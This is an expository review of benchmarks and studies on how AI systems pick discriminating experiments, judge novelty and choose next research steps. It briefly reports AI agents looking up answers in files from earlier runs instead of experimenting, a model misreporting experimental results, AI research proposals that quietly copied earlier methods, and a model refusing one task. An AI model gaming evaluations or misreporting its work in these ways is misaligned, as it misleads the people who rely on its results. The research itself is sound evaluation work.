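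In a 1980 version of the game that Klayman and Ha describe, the experimenters answered "DAX" for increasing triples and "MED" for all others, instead of "yes" and "no". People did much better, although they ran even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tried examples of each, so they tested triples that their first guess didn't cover, even though they weren't trying to refute it.

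### Language models with the same habit

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models 80 games of this kind. Each starting triple fits at least four rules, one of which is the answer. For example, the numbers 79, 43, 31 are all prime, never increase, are all positive and include at least one prime. The model alternates between stating a guess and testing a triple, for 45 rounds. It is told whether each triple fits the rule, but never whether a guess is right. A game counts as a success if any guess was right, which is generous, since a model could guess the rule while listing plausible ones and then abandon it.

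The study's count of eleven models includes three models twice, once with reasoning before they answer and once without. Without help, success ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning off, to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven ran more positive tests than negative ones.

The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people. They told the model either to pick a feature of the last triple and test a triple with the opposite feature, or to find two rules, DAX and MED. The average success rate rose from 42 to 56 percent, and the share of negative tests also rose. Those averages match only the six runs with reasoning on. In the five runs without it, the opposites prompt raised success from 19 to 25 percent, while the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13 percent.

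It would be natural to conclude that models succeed by running more negative tests. The three models that ran in both modes don't fit that explanation:

| | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Negative tests, reasoning off | Negative tests, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

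With reasoning on, all three models discovered more rules, even though a much smaller share of their tests were negative. They may have thought of better hypotheses, or chosen positive tests that happened to separate the remaining hypotheses. The share of negative tests can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't reflect whether each guess was too narrow or too broad.

In a further check, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the three Qwen models, with reasoning on, a list of 12 possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. The opposites prompt roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for the two larger models, but their success rates hardly changed, staying at 79 percent for one and rising from 77 to 79 percent for the other. The smallest model improved from 69 to 78 percent. All these rates are far above those in the open game, but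 part of the difference is luck, because five different blind guesses from a list of 12 would succeed 42 percent of the time.

The habit of testing opposites can also be trained. Training Qwen3-32B on tests it had written under the opposites prompt raised its success rate in the number games without the prompt from 41 to 64 percent. The model also improved from 57 to 77 percent at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. The same training made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's performance on this second task.

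### A benchmark that rewards negative tests

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with categories of things, partly because models have very likely read about that task in training. In one of the 100 games, the model is given three examples, a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier, and has to find the hidden category, which is "animal". On each of its 20 turns, it either makes a guess or tests three new items and states its current hypothesis. Another copy of the same model checks whether all three items belong to the hidden category and returns the result.

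The examples always come from a smaller category inside the hidden one, in this case vertebrates inside animals, so the first guess is usually too narrow. If the player guesses "vertebrates" and tests a sparrow, a trout and a frog, the answer is bound to be "yes". Only items outside the guess can refute it. A spider, a crab and a worm would do so by getting a "yes", but a chair, a table and a lamp would get a "no", which "vertebrates" and "animals" both predict.

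GPT-5.2-Chat won 75 percent of its games, the most of the 12 models, and GPT-5-Nano won the fewest, 12 percent. The best model without reasoning won 41 percent. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The link also held in an analysis of all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models, and mistakes by the answering copy made little difference. But the difficulty of the games may explain part of the link. Games about artifacts (man-made objects) had the most positive testing and the fewest wins, perhaps because the category is so varied that models found it hard to think of a hypothesis that covered it.

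The direction of the correlation also depends heavily on the benchmark's design. If the usual first guess were too broad, the models that ran mostly negative tests would get stuck instead.

Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used GPT-5-Mini to label how the hypothesis at each turn of the games related to the hidden category. For nearly every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the test turns. In many of the other turns it was partly right, so a positive test could also have refuted it. They then counted how many tests refuted the current hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest rate, 59 percent, but GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games with a rate of 50 percent.

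The models had partly right hypotheses in a larger share of turns in games they lost than in games they won. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the difference was 27 percentage points. In 92 percent of its lost games, that model also considered at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their spelling or number of syllables. These are failures to generate the right hypothesis, and more negative tests wouldn't necessarily fix them.

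Much stronger models than GPT-5.2-Chat have since come out. Nobody appears to have published results for them on either benchmark, but they would probably score higher, because newer models have improved at discovering hidden equations.

### Whether the rivals disagree

A model can run many negative tests and still fail to separate rival hypotheses, as one of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games shows. The hidden category was "artifact", and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. Nine of the model's 14 tests were negative. By turn 14, its tests had shown that gears, springs, pulleys, desks, sofas and lamps belonged to the category, and every answer so far fitted "man-made objects". The model then tested "non-living things" with a cat, a dog and a bird. The answer to this negative test was "no", which both hypotheses predict. The model guessed "non-living things", which was wrong.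 Testing a rock, a cloud and a puddle would have separated the two hypotheses.

Even when a test refutes a model's hypothesis, the model can fail to use the result. Earlier in the same game, the model tested a chair, a car and a computer under the hypothesis that every word contains the letter "o". Two of the three words don't, so the "yes" it received refuted the hypothesis. On the next turn, the model guessed that hypothesis anyway, explaining that all three words contain an "o".

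A better measure of a test is whether the hypotheses still in play disagree about its result, which is what expected information gain captures. Take Jhaveri and colleagues' starting triple 79, 43, 31 and suppose that its four rules are equally probable and that the model favours "all prime". The table shows whether each new triple would fit each rule:

| Triple | Test of "all prime" | All prime | Never increasing | All positive | At least one prime | Gain (bits) |
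|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 37 11 | positive | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 11 37 61 | positive | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.81 |
| 8 6 4 | negative | no | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| −4 6 8 | negative | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Scoring by the number of negative tests would give the last two triples equal credit and the second none. The score would also depend on which hypothesis the model happened to state. The student's 1, 4, 9 was a negative test of "add the same number each time" and a positive test of "any three numbers in order of magnitude", and it was informative because it fits the second rule but not the first.

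In a simulated game, an examiner can score tests this way by checking each one against the rules that still fit the answers so far. The examiner should also require the system to name at least one rival rule before each test and state what that rule predicts, because a system can raise its count of negative tests just by reversing features of the last triple. After 4, 6, 8, for example, that method gives the system no reason to choose 8, 6, 4 over −4, 6, 8.

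## Standard assays, recalled designs and apparent novelty

Anyone can reverse a feature of the last triple without thinking about the rival rules, and laboratory science has similar recipes. When asked about a strain that can't make tryptophan, a system may propose adding tryptophan because people usually do that with such strains. The proposal looks expert, but the experiment can't distinguish between H1, H2 and H3. A system can also earn undeserved credit by proposing something that only looks new.

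### When the usual assay is the right one

Standard assays are useful because other laboratories have already worked out the dose, the controls and the usual error rate, and have published results for comparison. An improvised assay rests on more untested assumptions, which makes Duhem's problem worse.

A low error rate can matter more than the choice of nutrient. With the original priors, anthranilate is more informative than indole if both assays are equally reliable. But a laboratory might have a well-tested indole assay that is wrong 10 percent of the time and have to improvise an anthranilate assay that is wrong 25 percent of the time. Indole would then yield 0.41 bits and anthranilate only 0.19.

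An examiner therefore shouldn't mark a design down for being familiar. The examiner needs to know whether the system would have chosen something else if the familiar assay had been useless, and one problem isn't enough to find out.

### A matched pair of problems

Suppose that earlier work has settled on H3. The strain has no working tryptophan synthase because of a mutation in or beside the enzyme's gene, and the new question is how the mutation causes this. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and then uses the RNA to build the protein, so there are at least three possibilities:

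- Silent gene: the cell no longer copies the gene into RNA.
- Unstable protein: the cell builds the enzyme, but the enzyme soon breaks down.
- Dead enzyme: the enzyme is stable, but the part that carries out the reaction doesn't work.

The budget allows one measurement, either of the gene's RNA or of the enzyme protein. Let the RNA measurement be the usual assay.

| | Amount of RNA | Amount of protein |
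|---|---|---|
| Silent gene | low | low |
| Unstable protein | normal | low |
| Dead enzyme | normal | normal |

In problem A, the rival hypotheses are a silent gene and an unstable protein. If they are equally probable and the readings are perfect, measuring RNA yields 1 bit of information and measuring protein yields none. In problem B, the rivals are an unstable protein and a dead enzyme, and under the same assumptions measuring protein yields 1 bit and measuring RNA yields none. The two problems have the same strain, budget and assays, and differ in only one hypothesis.

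A system that always measures RNA gets A right and B wrong, and one that always measures protein does the reverse. Both score 50 percent if the examiner counts single problems, but 0 if only pairs with two right answers count. A system that guesses gets both problems in a pair right a quarter of the time, so it would get ten pairs in a row right about once in a million attempts. A system that chooses correctly 95 percent of the time would get about 90 percent of the pairs right.

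The pair catches a system that recalls one assay for the whole topic, but it could miss one with a more specific habit, such as measuring RNA whenever the question mentions RNA. To catch that, the examiner can add to problem B a sentence about the RNA of an unrelated gene, which should not change the choice of assay. The examiner can also change a rival in the same conversation after the system answers A. Some of these changes should be irrelevant, because otherwise a system could pass by changing its answer every time.

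(Real cells are less tidy than the table, since some mutations that spoil a protein also make its RNA break down sooner. A system that points this out deserves credit.)

### Taking away the familiar names

Another approach is to remove the words that might trigger a memory. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, did this with 97 physics problems. In each one, a model sets the values of some variables, sees the result, and has to find the equation that connects them, with at most 100 experiments. A model that knows it is dealing with a pendulum, and that one variable is its length, can write down the textbook formula without running any. The researchers therefore gave the models less and less information:

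| What the model receives | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description of the problem | 66% solved | 63% | 23% |
| Names and meanings of the variables | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| Names only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| Labels such as "var_1" | 31% | 28% | 12% |

In the problems it solved, o4-mini ran an average of 7 experiments when given the full description and 20 when given only labels. o4-mini and Gemini solved problems with ten or more variables only when given the full description. But a model sometimes solved a problem with less information and failed it with more, so familiar words can also mislead.

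The fall from 66 to 31 percent does not isolate the effect of memory, because the full description also contains information from which a physicist could legitimately derive the equation. Removing it takes away the chance to reason from theory as well as the chance to recall, and a physicist would do worse without it too. An invented pathway described in words is better for separating recall from reasoning, because it changes the names but keeps the information. The scores also measure whether the model found the equation, not whether its experiments discriminated between rival equations. All three models date from early 2025 and are far behind today's.

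*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a test in which recalled knowledge is a hindrance. Rowstron and Chadha, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, built five virtual worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that differ from Earth's. They haven't published the rules, so that future models can't learn them in training.

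The Albert system runs the same model in several roles. After an initial exploration, a Theorist proposes several hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment using the three to six instruments available in that world. This cycle repeats for up to 24 hours. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best counted.

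GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and stronger models have come out since.

A model that only recited what it knew about chemistry would give the wrong rules here, so the five correct ones are good evidence that GPT-5.5 learned from its experiments. However, the scoring does not penalize false rules, so a model that finds three rules and makes up two gets the same score as one that reports only the three. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if models help to build such worlds, the worlds may suit the models. They report only how many rules each model found, although Albert's logs should record which hypotheses the Director had to choose from and whether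 the chosen experiment could separate them.

In early runs, some agents also avoided experimenting by looking for the answers in visible records of previous attempts, so the researchers had to isolate each run from the others. Keeping a problem out of the training text is therefore not enough if agents can find the answer in files from earlier runs.

An examiner can also use real problems that are unpublished, as the LabBench benchmark does with laboratory records. This keeps the result out of the model's training text, but the design is often still in it. For example, even if nobody has studied a particular yeast mutant, feeding anthranilate to tryptophan mutants is an old method.

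### Scrambling the results

When a system runs several rounds of experiments, the examiner can test for recall by scrambling the results it sees. A system that picks its experiments from memory will do equally well with real or scrambled results.

*BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) describes an agent that looks for genes affecting some trait of a cell. In each of five rounds, the agent chooses 128 genes to disrupt and is told which ones had an effect (the "hits"). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 21 percent more hits than the baseline methods. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), Gupta, Hartford and Liu reran the agent with the results randomly reassigned among the genes. On one dataset, it averaged 78.8 hits with real results and 79.4 with scrambled ones. It did slightly better with scrambled results on three of the five datasets, which suggests that it was relying on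 prior knowledge rather than the experimental results.

A newer model did benefit from seeing experimental results. In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) had models choose 1,000 of about 8,000 gene knockouts, in ten rounds, to find those that changed a particular feature of cells under the microscope. Random picks found 11 hits on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 29.3 with real results, 18.4 with scrambled results and 20.4 with none. The older Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from real results (21.8 hits, compared with 20.1 without them), probably in part because 45 percent of the genes it proposed weren't in the available set and the software replaced many of them with random picks.

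The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.6's choices depended on the results, but the software may be partly responsible, because it showed the model the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes, and related genes often share those letters. The model's usual strategy was to find one hit in a group of proteins that work together and then test the rest of the group. This is a sensible way to collect hits, but it is a run of positive tests that isn't designed to distinguish between rival explanations of the first hit.

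A second version of the agent kept a list of hypotheses, each marked as active, weakened or abandoned. It averaged 31.4 hits, 2.1 more than the first version. It was also given more data about each gene, so the small gain may not come from the list.

Seeing experimental results doesn't always help newer systems either. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared a language model that received repeated feedback during a search with one that made a single recommendation. Across 36 protein assays, it detected no advantage for repeated feedback, though it didn't show that the two approaches were equivalent.

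### Ideas that look new

None of these tests rewards novelty, but many people expect it from an AI scientist. The best-known comparison with human researchers is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). For this study, 49 experts in language technology each wrote one research idea on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors through better prompts, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which came from the agent.

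The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The human experts may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot. The ideas were also hard to judge. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

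Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to test the ideas by carrying them out. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics and spent about 100 hours on it. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the resulting papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

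| Average score | Human, idea only | Human, carried out | AI, idea only | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Carrying out an idea can't make it less new, so the fall in novelty scores suggests that the first reviewers were partly responding to how the proposals read.

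The second group of reviewers also noticed problems that the first had almost entirely missed, such as weak baselines (baselines are the simpler methods an experiment compares with a new one). One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. If it had been compared only with a prompt that never mentioned empathy, a good result could have meant either that the cascade works or that any request for empathy does. Only a comparison with the basic empathy prompt can distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a system that chooses its own rival hypotheses can pick ones that are easy to beat.

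### Copies that reviewers rate as novel

Some of the ideas weren't new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that each document was copied and to look for its source. The 50 documents, all AI-generated, were 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' agent, the four examples that Si's group had published, and ten papers from another system, the AI Scientist.

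The experts judged 18 of the 50 documents (36 percent) to be either direct copies of a method in one or two earlier papers or largely a mixture of two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24 percent of all the documents). The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples. One of the two proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which matched the weighted adjacency matrix in an earlier paper. The rest of the method also matched that paper's, step by step.

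The experts may have been too suspicious, because they had been told to expect copying. In four cases, the source authors' replies lowered a score by two points or more on the five-point scale. More importantly, nobody searched a set of human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that the AI copies more than people do. It does show that a high novelty rating is weak evidence that an idea is new.

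An examiner can likewise search for the published protocol nearest to a proposed experiment, but software isn't yet a reliable substitute for an expert. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 papers and tested whether various tools could trace them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 89 percent of the time when given both documents, and found the original 51 percent of the time when it had to search the literature. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, found none of the 36 they were given. These tools date from early 2025 and better ones may exist now, but failing to find a source is still weak evidence that an experiment is new.

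Finding an earlier design that closely matches the system's shows that the system could have recalled it, but doesn't prove that it did. People can also disagree about whether a match is close enough to count, as they have over an AI system's hypothesis about phages (viruses that infect bacteria). A matched pair avoids this argument because it tests whether the system chooses correctly when the rival hypotheses change, regardless of where the designs came from.

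A set of ideas can also be repetitive even when each one is new. Si and colleagues' agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose genes for 20 screens. Models from different developers also requested much the same mix of biological pathways, and differed less from one another than from simple statistical methods. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in human papers, which ratings of single ideas can't do.

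### Novelty and discriminating power

An experiment's novelty is independent of whether it separates the rival hypotheses. Suppose only H2 and H3 remain, and a system proposes giving the yeast a protein that glows when tryptophan is present, then filming single cells.

| | H2 and H3 predict the same result | H2 and H3 predict different results |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | add tryptophan, measure growth | add indole, measure growth |
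| Looks new | add tryptophan, film the glow | add indole, film the glow |

The glowing protein makes the bottom row look new, but the cells should glow in the same cases where they would grow, so only the choice of nutrient determines the column.

A reviewer who gives one overall mark could easily prefer the film of cells fed tryptophan to the plain indole test. In Si and colleagues' first study, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. An examiner can reduce this risk by scoring novelty separately and asking reviewers to write down what each hypothesis predicts before rating the idea.

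## Choosing the next experiment in real research

Working biologists rarely face a choice as clear as the one between indole and tryptophan. They have earlier results, some of them ambiguous, and nobody has written down the rival hypotheses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests AI agents in this situation. Each of its 20 tasks uses records from a real drug discovery or genomics laboratory, cut off at the point where the scientists had to make a decision. The agent gets the records without the scientists' interpretation or decision and has to commit to a next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided.

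GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. Three other agents scored between 18 and 30 percent. All the agents together did best at identifying things and worst at choosing:

| What the criterion asks for | Pass rate | Share that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
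| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Quantify or read out | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent, Opus, met 9 percent of the 70 criteria about experiment design.

### A cause or a bystander

The records in the drug-response task cover four treatments that kill cells. Within 15 minutes, one compound had set off a much stronger NF-κB response than the others. (NF-κB is a family of proteins that switch on genes when a cell is under stress.) Nothing in the records tested whether this response was killing the cells. It could be the cause of death, or a bystander that the compound sets off while killing the cells in some other way. It could even be protective, since NF-κB helps many cells survive. A prediction table for these hypotheses might look like this:

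| | Measure the NF-κB response again | Block NF-κB, then add the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | strong | fewer cells die |
| Bystander | strong | as many cells die |
| Protection | strong | more cells die |

Only the second experiment discriminates between the rival hypotheses, provided the blocking drug doesn't kill cells by itself. Four of the five agents designed a test of NF-κB's role but ranked that test second.

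Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the task again with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." It then met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. If one decision can change the score by 11 criteria, the benchmark's 406 criteria provide far fewer than 406 independent pieces of evidence.

They also added a sentence, different each time, for four other core decisions that every agent had got wrong. Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on these tasks rose from 33 to 64 percent. One task was to choose conditions for an enzyme that cuts DNA into fragments. All five agents had preferred the condition with the larger typical fragment size and ignored a large amount of uncut DNA. When told to judge the whole range of sizes, Astra picked the laboratory's condition, but its score on that task rose only from 35 to 40 percent.

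### What the added sentence supplied

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it. The sentences contained no new biology. The improvement is also unlikely to be luck. Even if Astra had an even chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without help, it would get all five right only 3 percent of the time. OpenAI's *GeneBench Pro*, a benchmark of 129 problems, describes a similar gap in its models "between noticing and acting".

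But the sentence about causes and bystanders supplied the reason for preferring one experiment to another, which is a large part of what the task was meant to test. It was like telling a student in the yeast example, "Choose the nutrient that could tell H2 from H3." The student would still have to work out that the nutrient is indole, but not that the experiment should separate H2 from H3. Astra showed that it could recognise a discriminating experiment when told to look for one. People who knew the answer had also written each sentence for its task. Kuroki and colleagues found that a general instruction to contrast the candidates' predictions did not measurably improve the choices of the models they tested.

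Alternatively, the sentence may have supplied an aim. By design, LabBench's instructions don't indicate what matters, so an agent has to guess what the laboratory wants to know. A company looking for a safe drug might sensibly test the compound on healthy cells before studying how it kills cells. An agent that ranked the experiments with safety in mind would lose marks even if it understood the biology.

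An examiner could investigate this by adding the sentence "Rank first the experiment that best separates the remaining explanations" to all 20 tasks. In some tasks, the right next step should be something else, such as repeating a doubtful measurement, so that an agent that merely obeys the sentence would get them wrong. The present evidence is thin because only one of the five decisions, the one about NF-κB, was clearly about which experiment to run next. The others included reviewing a model of chromosome structure and selecting RNA transcripts.

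### Whose answer counts as right

LabBench is small, and each agent attempted each task once. Astra's 95 percent interval runs from 34 to 48 percent. Only about three tasks, with 61 of the 406 criteria, are classed as design. The developers reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which pushes scores down. They say in their announcement that only human experts choose experiments reliably, but they give no score for biologists from other laboratories. Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, offers to produce such tasks at scale for paying partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need them.

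A more basic problem is that the criteria treat the laboratory's own decision as correct, even though a laboratory may choose an experiment because the reagent is already in the freezer. Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that his software company, Benchling, had to learn to separate such idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning to build its own benchmark. In the NF-κB case, the prediction table supports the laboratory's choice if the aim was to find out how the compound kills. For the other tasks, readers mostly have to trust the laboratory and the biologists who reviewed the tasks.

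Experts often disagree about research decisions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, keeping only confident judgements with a clear difference in score left 92 pairs, with an estimated 77 percent agreement. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60 percent of these pairs, and Claude Opus 5 was near chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little for a considered opinion. Scoring models by their agreement with experts would also penalise a model that judged research better than the experts whenever it disagreed with them.

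The alternative is to score by outcome, but a single outcome can reward the worse choice. Suppose the yeast strain lacks the last enzyme. An experimenter who starts with indole sees no growth and identifies the missing enzyme in one test, while one who starts with anthranilate needs two. Anthranilate is still the better first choice given the original priors, because it takes fewer tests on average. Scoring by outcome therefore requires many problems, or many attempts at the same one.

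*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) scores agents against what a laboratory later found instead of what it decided to do next. Most of its 52 tasks come from real records. The agent designs its own experiments, and a second agent plays the laboratory by looking up recorded results or calculating nearby ones with programs fitted to the laboratory's data. The final report must reach the right conclusion from evidence the agent gathered, and a report that falls short on any core item scores zero. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 points out of 100, and Opus 5.5 averaged 40.

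Opus scored zero on 16 of the 33 tasks that required experiments. The most common cause, which accounted for seven of the zeros, was that it accepted a mechanism without testing it against an alternative. In one task, an assay of sugar in oysters read about 30 percent too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out. It never tested the step that transferred one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70 percent of that volume.

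Wan and Zhu also compared Opus's actions with the plans it had written beforehand. In 11 cases, Opus lost marks on a decision it had stated in full in its plan. In nine of those, it ran the planned experiment and then misread or misreported the results. It also earned 62 percent of the marks for decisions it had not included in its plan. A benchmark that grades only the proposed next step, as LabBench does, can't detect these errors or the correct decisions missing from the plan.

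### Faster than the experts at machine learning

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They keep the problems secret but published an unused example. The task is to select 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of web text in nine languages, choosing those that best train a small language model to predict text in all nine.

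The tested model describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, the same for everyone, runs it on one GPU and reports the results, including a score on practice data. The final score comes from hidden data. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of GPU time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two of whom attempted each problem under the same conditions, and compared the model with the best human attempt.

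The main measure is the processor time the expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same score. A ratio of 2 means the model needed half as much time. Opus 5.5, which refused one of the eight problems, averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its final results were much closer to the experts'. Its improvement over a naive baseline was 1.14 times as large as theirs.

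Choosing experiments well in TasteVal depends partly on predicting their results. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, but the uncertainty interval includes zero improvement.

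The experts were better than the models at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The labelling model classed none of the models' or experts' submissions as inventions. Most of the experts' submissions, and most of the better model runs, combined published methods.

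### What could explain the contrast

Different models don't explain the contrast, since Opus 5.5 was tested on all three experiment benchmarks. Laboratory science as a subject doesn't seem to fully explain it either. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gave agents six problems based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. In each, the agent orders batches of measurements from a fixed list of designs, such as catalysts. It has to find good designs and then predict how unseen designs will rank. GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 72 percent of its trials, and Opus 5.5 in 67 percent.

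| | What the agent has to do | What its score depends on | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabBench | commit to a next step | the laboratory's decision | 40.5% of criteria |
| TwinLab-Bench | run experiments and report a conclusion | what the laboratory later found | 40.2 points out of 100 |
| Autonomous Science Bench | find good designs and predict others | measured performance | 67% of trials |
| TasteVal | improve a machine-learning result | hidden test data, compared with experts | 2.3 times as efficient |

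The last column shows that the model had more success finding something that worked than deciding which explanation was right. The numbers use different scales, so they can't show how much harder one benchmark is than another.

Fast feedback probably helps. Opus proposed about 24 experiments per attempt in TasteVal, so one poor choice mattered little, while in LabBench it made one decision and saw no result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the score and how it was calculated in four problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had seen their scores.

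Models may also have had more practice at machine learning. The code and papers are online, and a developer can run thousands of machine learning experiments and reward a model for good results. Biology experiments have to wait for cells to grow, and most laboratory notebooks are private. Singhal expects the training methods that worked for coding to work in biology too, once there are enough suitable tasks. None of these studies measured how much of the contrast comes from training. Astra's success with the added sentences suggests that missing facts are not the main problem in LabBench.

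Even within one field, the result can depend on which cases are selected. According to Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on decision points from real coding sessions. The model beat the human choice 64 percent of the time at 129 points where that choice had left room for improvement, but only about 20 percent of the time at 127 points where it was already strong.

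Scoring by agreement with experts can't be the whole explanation, because Opus also did poorly in TwinLab-Bench, which scored it against what turned out to be true. In both TwinLab-Bench and LabBench, the agent often has to separate rival explanations, which TasteVal doesn't require. Suppose a researcher working on the nine-language problem removes spam and also repeats the Zulu text, and the score improves. The researcher can get the better score by keeping both changes, but has to run each one alone to find out which helped. This difference in aim fits the results best, though TwinLab-Bench's rule of giving zero for any incomplete core item also lowers its scores.

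TasteVal could be adapted to test this. Half of the experts and half of the model runs would do the usual task. The others would get the same data, processor time and practice scores, but would have to report which of their changes caused the improvement. The coding agent would check their answers by running each change alone. If Opus did as well against the experts on the second task as on the first, the difference in aim would not explain its poor results in the laboratory benchmarks, and slow feedback or lack of practice would become more likely explanations.

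## Laboratory tests of what AI systems propose

The laboratory benchmarks score agents against results or decisions that people had already recorded. A few groups have gone further and tested an AI system's own proposals on real cells and materials. The two best-known systems are Google's AI co-scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. According to Nature Asia, *Nature* published papers on both on 19 May 2026. A drug that works is newsworthy whether or not the experiment could have distinguished between rival hypotheses, so each case has to be examined for what the alternatives were.

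### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

The AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and the agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's, rank them and revise the best. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells. Experts reviewed 30 candidates and the laboratory tested five, of which three were active against leukaemia cells. The researchers then tested three candidates that they considered novel for this disease, and one was active. They also tested seven drug combinations. The control was TK6, a line of non-leukaemic human blood cells, because a drug that harms TK6 as much as leukaemia cells may be toxic to cells in general.

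Four of the eight single drugs failed, so the tests could show a proposal to be wrong. But each test compared only two hypotheses, that the drug works and that it doesn't. People also narrowed the 30 candidates to the five that were tested, which makes it hard to say how much of the success rate is due to the system.

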